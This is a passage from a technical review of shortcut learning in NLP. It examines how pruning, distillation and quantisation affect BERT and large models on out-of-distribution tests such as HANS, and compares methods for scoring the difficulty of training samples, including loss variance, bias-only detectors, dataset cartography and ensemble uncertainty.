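$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

They then removed the 28 heads with the lowest scores. Each head uses four matrices of 768 by 64 weights, so 28 heads account for about 5.5 million weights, or 5% of the model.

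Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The usual method takes the teacher's output probabilities as a soft target. Where the label is simply "entailment", the teacher might give entailment 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p^T$ and the student's $p^S$, which is zero when they are equal:

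$$D_{KL}(p^T \,\|\, p^S) = \sum_k p^T_k \log\frac{p^T_k}{p^S_k}$$

The distilled models in the study, DistilBERT and MiniLM, have six layers and 66 million weights. Both learned from BERT on general text before any fine-tuning, MiniLM by imitating BERT's attention patterns. Du and colleagues then fine-tuned them on each task in the ordinary way, so they could not have copied a shortcut from a teacher already trained on the task.

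### Accuracy on HANS and FEVER

At 40% sparsity, MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.0%, but HANS accuracy fell from 59.8% to 54.7%. Most of that drop had already happened at 20% sparsity, where HANS accuracy was 55.5% and MNLI accuracy was slightly higher than the full model's. Removing attention heads had a similar effect. Three models with 28 heads removed scored between 84.0% and 84.2% on MNLI and between 53.7% and 55.5% on HANS. The distilled models DistilBERT and MiniLM lost one or two points on MNLI and fell to 51.2% and 51.4% on HANS, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

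The FEVER results for pruning are weaker. At 40% sparsity, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or about 12 samples, on the first symmetric test set and by 0.5 points on the second. Distillation did more harm, with DistilBERT losing 1.7 points on the ordinary development set but 7.0 and 4.1 on the symmetric sets. On PAWS, every model scored lower than always answering "non-duplicate" would, so small differences there are not very informative.

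The case against pruning therefore depends mostly on HANS, where scores vary considerably between runs. Du and colleagues don't report this variation, but Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points over four runs of BERT-large, a bigger version of the model. If the variation is similar here, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 2 points. A fall of 5 points is then probably real, but differences of a point or two between compressed models could easily be due to chance.

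All the comparisons use the same three runs of the full model, so an unusually good baseline would make every compressed model look worse. But the baseline of 59.8% does not look unusually high, because Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from BERT on the same test.

### Relative bias and its flaw

To compare models with different accuracies, Du and colleagues calculate the share of in-distribution accuracy that a model loses out of distribution, then divide it by the same share for full BERT. They call the result relative bias:

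$$\Delta = \frac{F_{dev} - F_{OOD}}{F_{dev}}, \qquad F_{bias} = \frac{\Delta_{compressed}}{\Delta_{BERT}}$$

Here $F_{dev}$ is accuracy on the development set and $F_{OOD}$ is accuracy on the OOD test. For full BERT on MNLI and HANS, $\Delta = (84.2 - 59.8)/84.2 = 0.290$. For the model at 40% sparsity, $\Delta = (84.0 - 54.7)/84.0 = 0.349$. The relative bias is $0.349/0.290 = 1.204$, so the fraction of accuracy lost is about 20% larger for the pruned model than for full BERT.

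Relative bias becomes unreliable when OOD accuracy approaches chance. Between 60% and 70% sparsity, MNLI accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.8% and HANS accuracy from 52.8% to 52.2%. The model got worse on both tests, yet its relative bias improved from 1.266 to 1.249. HANS accuracy was already close to the 50% expected by chance and had little room to fall, while MNLI accuracy could still drop. A model that guesses at random would score 33.3% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, which gives a relative bias of about −1.7, far better than any model in the study.

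A simple alternative measure is the share of BERT's advantage over chance on HANS that a compressed model keeps. Full BERT scores 9.8 points above the 50% chance level, and the last column of the table gives each model's margin over chance as a share of those 9.8 points.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias | Margin over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 | 100% |
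| 20% sparsity | 84.4% | 55.5% | 1.182 | 56% |
| 40% sparsity | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.204 | 48% |
| 60% sparsity | 83.4% | 52.8% | 1.266 | 29% |
| 70% sparsity | 81.8% | 52.2% | 1.249 | 22% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.289 | 12% |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.309 | 14% |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.247 | 16% |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.229 | 22% |

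By this measure, pruning does more harm at each step. Some of the published relative biases are slightly wrong. For example, applying the formula to DistilBERT's accuracies gives 1.304, but the published value is 1.289.

### The gap between easy and hard samples

Du and colleagues also tested the pruned models on the easy and hard parts of the MNLI development set, as sorted by a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. At 40% sparsity, accuracy was 91.0% on the easy samples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grew to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity. These differences between pruned models gave Du and colleagues the idea of estimating a training sample's difficulty from how much its loss varies with sparsity.

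They describe the compressed models as overfitting to the easy samples. Overfitting here refers to a gap in accuracy between easy and hard samples in the development set, which the models never trained on, whereas the word usually means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. As pruning increased sparsity, accuracy fell in both groups, but it fell further on the hard one.

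The widening gap is consistent with a growing reliance on cues in the hypothesis, but a general loss of ability could also cause it. The strongest of the older NLI models that Gururangan and colleagues tested had a gap of 23.5 points without compression. Du and colleagues found that training became unstable above 70% sparsity, with a large drop in ordinary accuracy, and left such models out of their main comparison.

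Pruning BERT to 40% sparsity lowers its accuracy on HANS, where word overlap misleads the model, but hardly lowers it on samples that are hard for a hypothesis-only classifier. Full BERT's accuracy on the whole development set is only 0.2 points higher than the pruned model's. Unless full BERT did worse on the easy samples, it can have been only about half a point better on the hard ones.

An average can hide changes in individual predictions. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of BERT for each of eight pruning methods and several sparsities, and another 30 without pruning. They then identified the test samples where the pruned and unpruned copies had different majority predictions. Using many copies ensures that these differences don't come from one unlucky run. With iterative magnitude pruning and continued fine-tuning, the majority prediction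 changed on 3% of SNLI test samples at 20% sparsity, 6% at 50% and 12% at 70%.

Pruning reduced accuracy on these samples much more than it reduced average accuracy. This is partly because the samples were chosen for having changed predictions, but the unpruned models also did worse on them than on the rest of the test set. Across the study's datasets, the affected texts were generally longer and contained more difficult words. Tropeano and colleagues did not test whether a shortcut was present, so their results do not show that shortcuts caused the larger drop.

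### Is small size the cause?

Du and colleagues tested whether compressed models might do badly on HANS simply because they are small. They added two undistilled models with as many weights as DistilBERT. One consisted of the first six layers of BERT, and the other was a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. Averaged over the three tasks, relative bias was 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, compared with 1.155 and 1.130 for the two undistilled models. They conclude that small size is not the whole cause and that the compression process plays a significant part.

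The accuracies support a more limited conclusion. On HANS, all four small models scored between 51.2% and 52.2%, at least 7.6 points below full BERT. Distillation can account for at most one point of that difference, which is well within the variation between runs. FEVER gives better support, because the model pretrained from scratch beat both distilled models by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the symmetric sets. But that model also beat them on the ordinary development set, and the truncated BERT did no better than MiniLM.

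Du and colleagues also point out that the three models with 28 heads removed are the same size but differ on HANS. Those differences are less than two points, so they could be chance. Comparing cuts of different sizes gives better evidence. Removing attention heads that hold 5% of BERT's weights lowered its HANS score by 4 to 6 points, while setting 70% of the weights in its layers to zero lowered it by 7.6. If only the number of weights mattered, the smaller cut should have done much less harm.

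Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, made a similar comparison with BERT and T5 models of several sizes. They used teachers that had already learned the task, and combined distillation with ordinary training and with eight methods meant to reduce shortcut learning. On MNLI and QQP, the students did worse than their larger teachers both in distribution and on OOD tests of specially written hard samples, and agreed with them less often on the OOD samples. A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students with ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger, base-sized one widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

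Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the students' size without a teacher, and describe these as less biased because the gap between their in-distribution and OOD scores was smaller. The gap was smaller mainly because these models did worse on in-distribution data, while their OOD scores stayed within about one point of the distilled models' scores. Like relative bias, the gap can improve just because a model gets worse at its ordinary task. On this evidence, distillation raises a small model's ordinary accuracy and leaves its accuracy on hard samples about the same.

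The students may be weaker because they have fewer components to fall back on. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2 on continuing a sequence of numbers. They disabled the attention head that detects numbers by replacing its output with an average from scrambled sequences. This reduced the preference for the correct answer by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. Students also depended more on single components in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a distilled 4-billion-parameter version.

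BERT's improvement on HANS depends on extra heads that build on the output of earlier ones, so a model with little spare capacity may have trouble improving in the same way. But Haskins and Adams did not test shortcuts, and without undistilled models of the same size, they could not tell whether distillation or size was responsible for their results.

### Pruned models that do better on HANS

Liu and colleagues got a different result from pruning in their 2022 study. They fine-tuned a BERT model, then looked for a smaller network inside it using two methods, iterative magnitude pruning and mask training. Mask training gives each weight a score and keeps only the weights that score above a threshold. Training adjusts the scores but not the weights.

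With an ordinary training loss, both methods slightly outperformed full BERT on HANS and PAWS. Liu and colleagues suggest that pruning may remove some of the weights involved in the shortcut. Some PAWS scores rose as in-distribution performance collapsed, which they attribute to the class imbalance.

The improvement was larger when they pruned with a loss that gives less importance to samples a bias-only model can answer. The pruned networks were more accurate than full BERT on the OOD tests at sparsities from 20% to 70%, and kept at least 95% of full BERT's in-distribution performance. At 90% sparsity, performance fell sharply. Since mask training leaves the weights unchanged, a BERT model that relies on shortcuts must already contain a smaller network that relies on them less.

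Most of this larger gain comes from the loss, not from pruning. On HANS, the full BERT-large model scored 69.4% with ordinary training and 76.3% with the special loss. With the same loss, a network at 50% sparsity scored 75.4%. Pruning halved the number of weights in the layers and kept nearly all of the improvement, but didn't add to it.

Liu and colleagues also added HANS training samples to the data used to find the network, and accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%. This shows what the network can represent, but not what pruning would find without those samples. A full BERT model also reaches 100% after training on HANS.

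Du and colleagues measured how common compression methods affect a model, while Liu and colleagues searched for networks that are both small and robust. A search can find such networks even if ordinary pruning usually does harm. The results conflict only on pruning with an ordinary loss, which lowered HANS accuracy in one study and raised it slightly in the other, though the training procedures differed in several ways.

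| | Du and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before pruning | Pretrained BERT | BERT already fine-tuned on the task |
| Epochs on MNLI, full model | 5 | 3 |
| Epochs on MNLI, pruned model | 5, with pruning during them | 3, then up to 5 more with pruning |
| Learning rate on MNLI | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Runs | 3 | 4 |
| Measure on PAWS | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |

Training time is the most likely explanation for the different results, since Tu and colleagues found that performance on HANS improved late in training. Liu and colleagues trained their full model for three epochs and their pruned models for longer, so the extra training could account for some or all of the small improvement. Du and colleagues trained every model for five epochs, but the pruned ones needed part of that time to recover from the loss of weights. That would leave them less time to learn from the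 exceptions, which could explain why even light pruning did so much damage.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of a model that researchers evaluate, may also have improved the results of mask training. Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, which tended to favour early ones that did badly on OOD tests. They therefore considered only checkpoints from the last 30% of training for networks found by mask training in a fine-tuned BERT, but did not apply this limit to the full model. Neither study trained a full model for as long as the second study trained its pruned ones, though doing so would be the simplest way to find out whether pruning itself helps.

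### Compressed large models in 2026

Developers now also compress large models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives its results for one method of each kind. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

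| Model | Compression | MMLU | GSM8K | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| | Quantisation to 4 bits (AWQ) | 61.2 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| | Pruning, 50% sparsity (SparseGPT) | 48.3 | 36.9 | 68.5 |
| | Distillation (Minitron-Width) | 58.0 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 71.8 | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| | Quantisation to 4 bits (AWQ) | 70.8 | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| | Pruning, 50% sparsity (SparseGPT) | 66.7 | 74.9 | 63.5 |
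| | Distillation (Low-Rank Clone) | 64.5 | 64.3 | 71.5 |

Quantisation did the least harm. Pruning and distillation generally preserved knowledge better than reasoning, though the damage to each varied with the model and its size. At 50% sparsity, Wanda, another pruning method, reduced the GSM8K accuracy of a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights from 41.3% to 4.8%, and that of a 14-billion-weight version from 89.3% to 79.0%.

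The OOD score in the table combines results on product reviews, synthetic medical cases, and requests that may call for an outside tool. The models may not have seen much text of these kinds, but the tests were not designed to break a cue that worked in training, so the score does not measure reliance on shortcuts. The distilled Llama's low score comes mostly from the tool requests, where it fell from 68.5 to 18.7. On product reviews it fell only from 92.2 to 90.0. Similarly, a model can lose the ability to solve multi-step mathematics problems whether or not it ever used a shortcut.

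BBQ, a test of social bias in the same study, is more relevant to shortcut learning because a model can answer its questions from a stereotype instead of from the passage. Pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's accuracy on BBQ from 79.2% to 50.5%, and both distilled versions scored about 44%. Qwen lost less than 4 points with the same pruning method and almost nothing with distillation. But we can't tell from overall accuracy whether the new errors followed the stereotype, as they would if the models relied on it more, or were unrelated to it.

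How much compression harms a model is also hard to predict. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, applied the same pruning and quantisation settings to twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The increase in loss on mathematics, code and question answering differed by a factor of about 100 between models, and the ability that declined most varied between model families.

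In separate distillation experiments, repeating a small set of training data about twelve times made students worse at question answering. With nine times as much distinct data and the same amount of training, students instead improved on new questions from the same source as the original test. On two other question-answering datasets, the more varied data reduced the harm, but students still did not outperform the starting model. This is a general failure to transfer to new data, which could occur without any shortcut.

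The data used to decide which weights to remove can greatly affect a pruned model's accuracy. SparseGPT chooses them using a small sample of text, by default ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55.0% at the same sparsity. A sample in which a shortcut nearly always works might similarly lead a pruning method to discard weights that matter only when the shortcut fails, though their experiment did not test this. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) prunes selected neurons from a single layer of a large model to counter shortcut learning.

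## Estimating the uncertainty of a training sample

Pruning widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard samples, so the change in a sample's loss under pruning may show whether it is easy or hard. In their compression study, Du and colleagues used this idea to score every training sample without naming a shortcut in advance. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, that rare attributes were over-represented among the images that pruning affected most.

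### Loss variance and difficulty degree

Du and colleagues prune BERT to five sparsity levels between 20% and 85%. They run all five models on each training sample and record the losses, $l_{i,t}$, where $i$ is the sample and $t$ the sparsity level. The loss variance is the average squared distance of the five losses from their mean:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(l_{i,t} - \bar{l}_i)^2, \qquad n = 5$$

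They then rescale it to a difficulty degree:

$$d_i = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{V_{max} - V_{min}}\,(v_i - V_{min})$$

$V_{min}$ and $V_{max}$ are the smallest and largest variances in the training set. The sample whose loss varies least gets a degree of $\alpha$, and the one whose loss varies most gets 1. Du and colleagues treat samples near $\alpha$ as shortcut samples and those near 1 as hard. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP. In the final training stage, samples with a lower degree get less confident soft targets.

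The table applies the formulas to three constructed samples, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Sample | Losses, from lowest to highest sparsity | Mean loss | Loss variance | Difficulty degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00052 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.344 | 1 |
| C | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.004 | 0.505 |

For sample A, all five models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9 or more. For sample B, that probability falls from 0.74 to 0.15 as sparsity rises. The method handles both as intended. For sample C, the probability never exceeds 0.1, so every model is wrong. But the losses are all about equally high, so the variance is tiny and the degree is

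$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.004 - 0.00052}{0.344 - 0.00052} \approx 0.505$$

The method therefore treats sample C as a shortcut sample. But C could instead be a sample that contradicts the shortcut, like the pair about the doctor and the actor when every model in the set follows the overlap rule.

Another weakness of the rescaling is that it depends on the single largest variance. Suppose the training set also contains a sample with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 3.0 and 6.0, which has a variance of 5.22. The degree of sample B then drops from 1 to 0.533, although its losses have not changed. In a training set the size of MNLI, one erratic sample could push almost all the others towards $\alpha$. Using each sample's rank, or capping the largest variances, would prevent this.

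Both weaknesses are inferred from the formula, and Du and colleagues do not report them as results. The second seems to conflict with their choice of settings. For a comparison method that softens all samples equally, they use a degree of 0.9 and describe this as the same level of regularisation as in their own method. On MNLI, an average degree of 0.9 would put the average variance 80% of the way from the smallest to the largest, so most samples would have to be nearly as unstable as the most unstable one.

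The variance also doesn't depend on the order of the losses. If sample B's losses fell from 1.9 to 0.3 as sparsity rose, its degree would still be 1. Yet a sample that becomes easier as the model loses weights may well be one that the model can answer from a simple cue.

### Agreement with the hypothesis-only split

Du and colleagues tested the variance on the MNLI development set. They labelled the samples with low variance "easy" and the rest "hard", then compared these labels with the split from a hypothesis-only classifier. The two agreed on 82.8% of samples, whereas labelling every sample "easy" would give 56% agreement.

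This agreement is surprisingly high. Labelling a sample easy whenever the model at 40% sparsity answers it correctly would match the split on only 62% of samples, because that model also gets most of the hard samples right.

Lucky guesses should also limit the agreement. If the easy group contained 2,150 of them, the highest number that seemed possible earlier, a method that detects only real cues would agree with the split on at most 78% of samples. An agreement of 82.8% is plausible only if the group contains fewer than about 1,700 lucky guesses. The agreement also depends on the boundary between low and high variance, which the paper does not give.

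The models had never trained on the development samples, but the method has to score training samples. After five epochs, a model may have memorised many of the exceptions to a shortcut, so its losses on them may be low. The variance can still identify them if pruning undoes some of the memorisation.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found a similar effect by disturbing the inputs of an image classifier instead of its weights. He used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. After training converged, he blurred each training image and checked whether the predicted label changed. The prediction changed for 70.4% of the images where the background contradicted the label, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two groups where it matched.

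Of the 462 images Kumar flagged, 169 had a contradicting background, a precision of 36.6%. Most flagged images were ordinary because only 240 of the 4,795 images had a contradicting background. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and one strength of blur, so this is modest support for the idea that memorised samples are fragile.

### Bias-only models as detectors

A more direct estimate is the probability that a bias-only model, which can use little except the shortcut, assigns to the correct label. A probability near 1 suggests a shortcut sample, and one near 0 suggests that the shortcut points to the wrong label. If the shortcut is absent, the probability should be close to the label's overall frequency. Unlike loss variance, this estimate can distinguish a misleading shortcut from a missing one.

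Hand-made bias-only models, built for a known shortcut such as word overlap, take very little compute to train, but their predictions can make samples that depend on any other shortcut look hard.

Their probabilities may also be inaccurate, and many training objectives use them directly to adjust the loss. When a well-calibrated model gives a label a probability of 0.8, that label is correct about 80% of the time. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies for four detectors. The table gives this gap in percentage points, before and after two corrections.

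| Detector | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap features, MNLI | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 |
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 |
| BERT trained on a small sample of MNLI | 7.41 | 3.07 | 1.45 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number before the softmax. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.79, but dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.58. The order of the labels stays the same. Dirichlet calibration learns a separate adjustment for each combination of labels, so it can correct more errors and also change the predicted label. On MNLI, the overlap model and the small-sample BERT were overconfident, while the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

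The small-sample BERT in the table follows the method of Utama and colleagues, which doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. They trained what they call a shallow model on 2,000 samples for MNLI and 500 for QQP. They chose settings that gave 60% to 70% accuracy on the remaining training samples, with over 90% of predictions above 0.9 confidence. These requirements guarantee overconfidence, because average confidence must exceed 0.84 while accuracy is at most 0.70. Utama and colleagues wanted confident errors because these make the exceptions to a shortcut stand out, but such a model also needs the kind of correction that Xiong and colleagues tested.

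The detector learns from only 2,000 samples, so the cues it picks up could depend on chance. Utama and colleagues therefore trained ten shallow models with different random samples and starting weights, and tested them on two splits of the MNLI development set, made with an overlap classifier and a hypothesis-only classifier.

On the overlap split, the detectors' accuracy was 79% to 85% for easy samples and 56% to 59% for hard ones. On the hypothesis-only split, it was 72% to 77% for easy samples and 48% to 50% for hard ones. The detectors therefore picked up both shortcuts quite consistently. They also did much better than chance on both hard groups, so they had probably learned some of the task too. Utama and colleagues saw one run fail completely, with random predictions and 33% accuracy, but such a run is easy to notice and repeat.

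In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the detector instead of its data. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with about 4 million weights, on the whole training set. It scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS it was right on 99.8% of the entailed samples and 0.4% of the others, so it almost always followed the overlap rule.

Sanh and colleagues then examined 1,000 training samples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. Known shortcuts could explain 86% of these errors, though Sanh and colleagues do not report how many other MNLI sentence pairs share at least five words, which may be common when the sentences are long.

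The detector must be too weak to learn much of the real task. Sanh and colleagues tried a stronger detector, a version of BERT with 41.4 million weights, and trained the main model to avoid its mistakes. The main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI. The detector had learned much of the real task, so training steered the main model away from correct reasoning.

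### Confidence and variability during training

A single training run can also show how difficult a sample is. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the correct label after each of $E$ epochs and calculate its mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

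They call $\mu_i$ confidence and $\sigma_i$ variability. Confidence here refers to the correct label, even if the model predicts a different one. Samples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

This method separates the always-wrong sample from the always-right one. If the five losses in the constructed example came from five epochs, sample A would have a confidence of 0.93 and a variability of 0.02. Sample C would have a similar variability, 0.01, but a confidence of only 0.08. Sample B would be ambiguous, with a confidence of 0.43 and a variability of 0.22. The method of Du and colleagues could make the same distinction without running any more models, because a mean confidence can be computed from the outputs of its five pruned models.

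The measurements require a full training run with predictions saved at each epoch, which adds little work for anyone already planning to fine-tune the model. But they show only that a model learned a sample quickly, not whether it used a shortcut.

The hard-to-learn group also mixes different kinds of sample, including mislabelled ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some easy samples and retrained the model, many of those samples moved towards the hard-to-learn region. They also used low confidence to find suspected labelling errors, and human checkers found that many were mislabelled or ambiguous.

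*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) uses the same measurements to judge the quality of Russian datasets. Among 49,123 texts labelled by emotion, 1.3% were hard to learn, compared with 18.4% of the 2,337 samples in TERRa, an entailment dataset. The study treats such differences as a sign of label noise, but entailment may also be a harder task than recognising emotions, and the smaller dataset gives the model less to learn from. The study used only one base model, and nobody manually checked the flagged samples.

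### Noise, lack of knowledge and disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and remains however much similar data a model trains on. The two versions of the question about 20th-century music, on which the raters disagreed, are an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. For example, a model that has seen too few passive sentences may be uncertain about who paid whom, even though the answer is clear.

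An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, offers a way to estimate the two. The calculation uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when a model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. For $M$ models with predictions $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

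The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models and represents noise. The second term measures the models' disagreement and represents lack of knowledge.

Suppose three models choose between three labels. If each gives every label a probability of one third, the models agree, and all the uncertainty counts as noise. If each is certain of a different label, the average prediction is again one third for every label, but all the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge. If all three are certain of the same label, both terms are zero, whether or not that label is correct.

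Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested how shortcuts affect these two terms. They grouped images of the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and added a colour that identified the class. They coloured either the whole image or one pixel, in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on zeros, which the networks had never seen.

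When at least 95% of the training images had the whole-image colour, the networks often predicted different classes for the same image of a zero, each with almost full confidence. The published results cover only the 20% of predictions that were least certain. Without a shortcut, both kinds of uncertainty varied widely from image to image. The single-pixel shortcut produced the same disagreement to a lesser degree, and when every training image contained the pixel, the networks' predictions agreed more in later epochs.

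Wimmer and colleagues also point out that an ensemble can show no disagreement if every member learns the same shortcut. Disagreement can therefore be high in models that don't use shortcuts and low in models that do. The experiment used simple images and very small networks, so it is unclear how often either pattern occurs in language models that start from the same pretrained weights.

The disagreement also appeared on images without the colour. On a training image with the colour, networks relying on it would all give the same confident answer. To use disagreement on training data, researchers would probably have to hold out part of the data when training each model and compare predictions on that part. Otherwise the models may agree on a hard sample just because they have all memorised it.

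Training several models takes a lot of compute. Dropout needs less because a single network makes several predictions for each sample, each with different randomly chosen parts switched off. But the predictions all come from the same trained weights, so they are even more likely than those of separate models to rely on the same shortcut. The five pruned models in the loss-variance method have a similar weakness because they share their pretrained starting point and training data. If they all follow the overlap rule, an exception to it may look like sample C.

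### Distance from a pretrained model's features

A pretrained model can also score samples before any training on the task. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, convert each training image $x$ into a feature vector $g$ using a model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions. They then compare two distances:

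$$RMD(x,y) = (g-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu_y) - (g-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{all}^{-1}(g-\mu)$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average vector for images with label $y$, and $\mu$ is the average for all images. The matrices $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_{all}$ adjust for how widely the features vary within classes and overall. A sample gets a low score, meaning easy, if it is close to the centre of its class and far from the overall centre. (The published equations have a minus sign in front of each distance, which would reverse the ranking, but the examples in the paper fit the version above.)

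The scores predicted errors well. A separate image classifier misclassified nearly 90% of the 500 validation images with the highest scores. Mislabelling an image also raised its score, but the amount depended on the mistake, so a plausible labelling error can still score like an easy sample. One image of a tusker, a kind of elephant, scored −155 with its correct label and 680 when labelled "airplane". Labelled "African elephant", it scored −112, still far closer to the easiest images in its class than to the hardest, which scored between 239 and 290.

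Cui and colleagues did not test the method on text or shortcuts. A pretrained language model's features might reflect a cue such as word overlap. An entailed pair with high overlap would then be typical of its class and get a low score, while an unusual sentence would get a high score even if it involved no shortcut.

They also use their score to discourage confident predictions on hard samples, which may be ambiguous or mislabelled, whereas Du and colleagues reduce confidence on easy samples, which may contain a shortcut. Both choices can make sense, but they address different problems, and a difficulty score alone is not enough to determine which problem a sample has.

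The methods differ considerably in cost and in the samples they confuse.

| Estimate | What it needs | Extra computation | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss variance | A model to prune | Five pruned models, each run on all training samples | Samples that are always right and always wrong |
| Hand-made bias-only model | A known shortcut | Very little | Hard samples and samples with an unknown shortcut |
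| Shallow or small model | A detector of suitable strength | One short training run and one pass over the data | Shortcut samples and samples learned properly |
| Confidence and variability | Predictions from every epoch | Little, if fine-tuning happens anyway | Mislabelled samples and exceptions to a shortcut |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained models | One full training run per model | Real knowledge and a shortcut that all models share |
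| Disagreement under dropout | One trained model | Several passes over the data | The same, probably more often |
| Feature distance | A suitable pretrained model | A few passes over the data | Unusual samples and hard ones |

### Why mislabelled samples look hard

Suppose the label of the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" is accidentally changed from the correct "entailment" to "neutral". A model that follows the overlap rule gives "neutral" a low probability. It also gives a low probability to the correct label of the pair about the doctor and the actor, where the rule fails. The loss is high in both cases, and the model can lower it by memorising the sample. Only a model that already processes passive sentences correctly can distinguish the wrong label from the correct one.

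Mislabelled samples could easily outnumber the exceptions. If just 1% of the MNLI training labels were wrong, about 3,900 samples would be mislabelled, compared with the 727 overlap exceptions that Tu and colleagues counted.

Mislabelled samples and exceptions to a shortcut are so alike that some researchers use the same tools to find both. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses a method for detecting labelling errors to look for exceptions to a shortcut. The method estimates how much a sample's own loss would rise if that sample were removed from training. For an ordinary sample the rise is small, because the model can still answer it from what it learned elsewhere. The rise is larger for mislabelled samples and exceptions to a shortcut, because both contradict what the model learned from the other samples.

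Other methods try to separate hard but correctly labelled samples from mislabelled ones by following them during training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, trained classifiers on medical images. In one example, the entropy of the predictions followed nearly the same curve for a mislabelled image as for a hard but correctly labelled one. However, predictions for hard, correctly labelled images generally matched the label at some points in training and not at others, while predictions for mislabelled images usually disagreed with the label throughout.

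Their score adds up the entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not:

$$SEI_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}s_i^{(t)}\,H\big(p_i^{(t)}\big), \qquad s_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the prediction matches the label}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A strongly negative total suggests a labelling error. Li, Zheng and colleagues give some randomly chosen images a made-up extra label and use the average score of those images as the cut-off.

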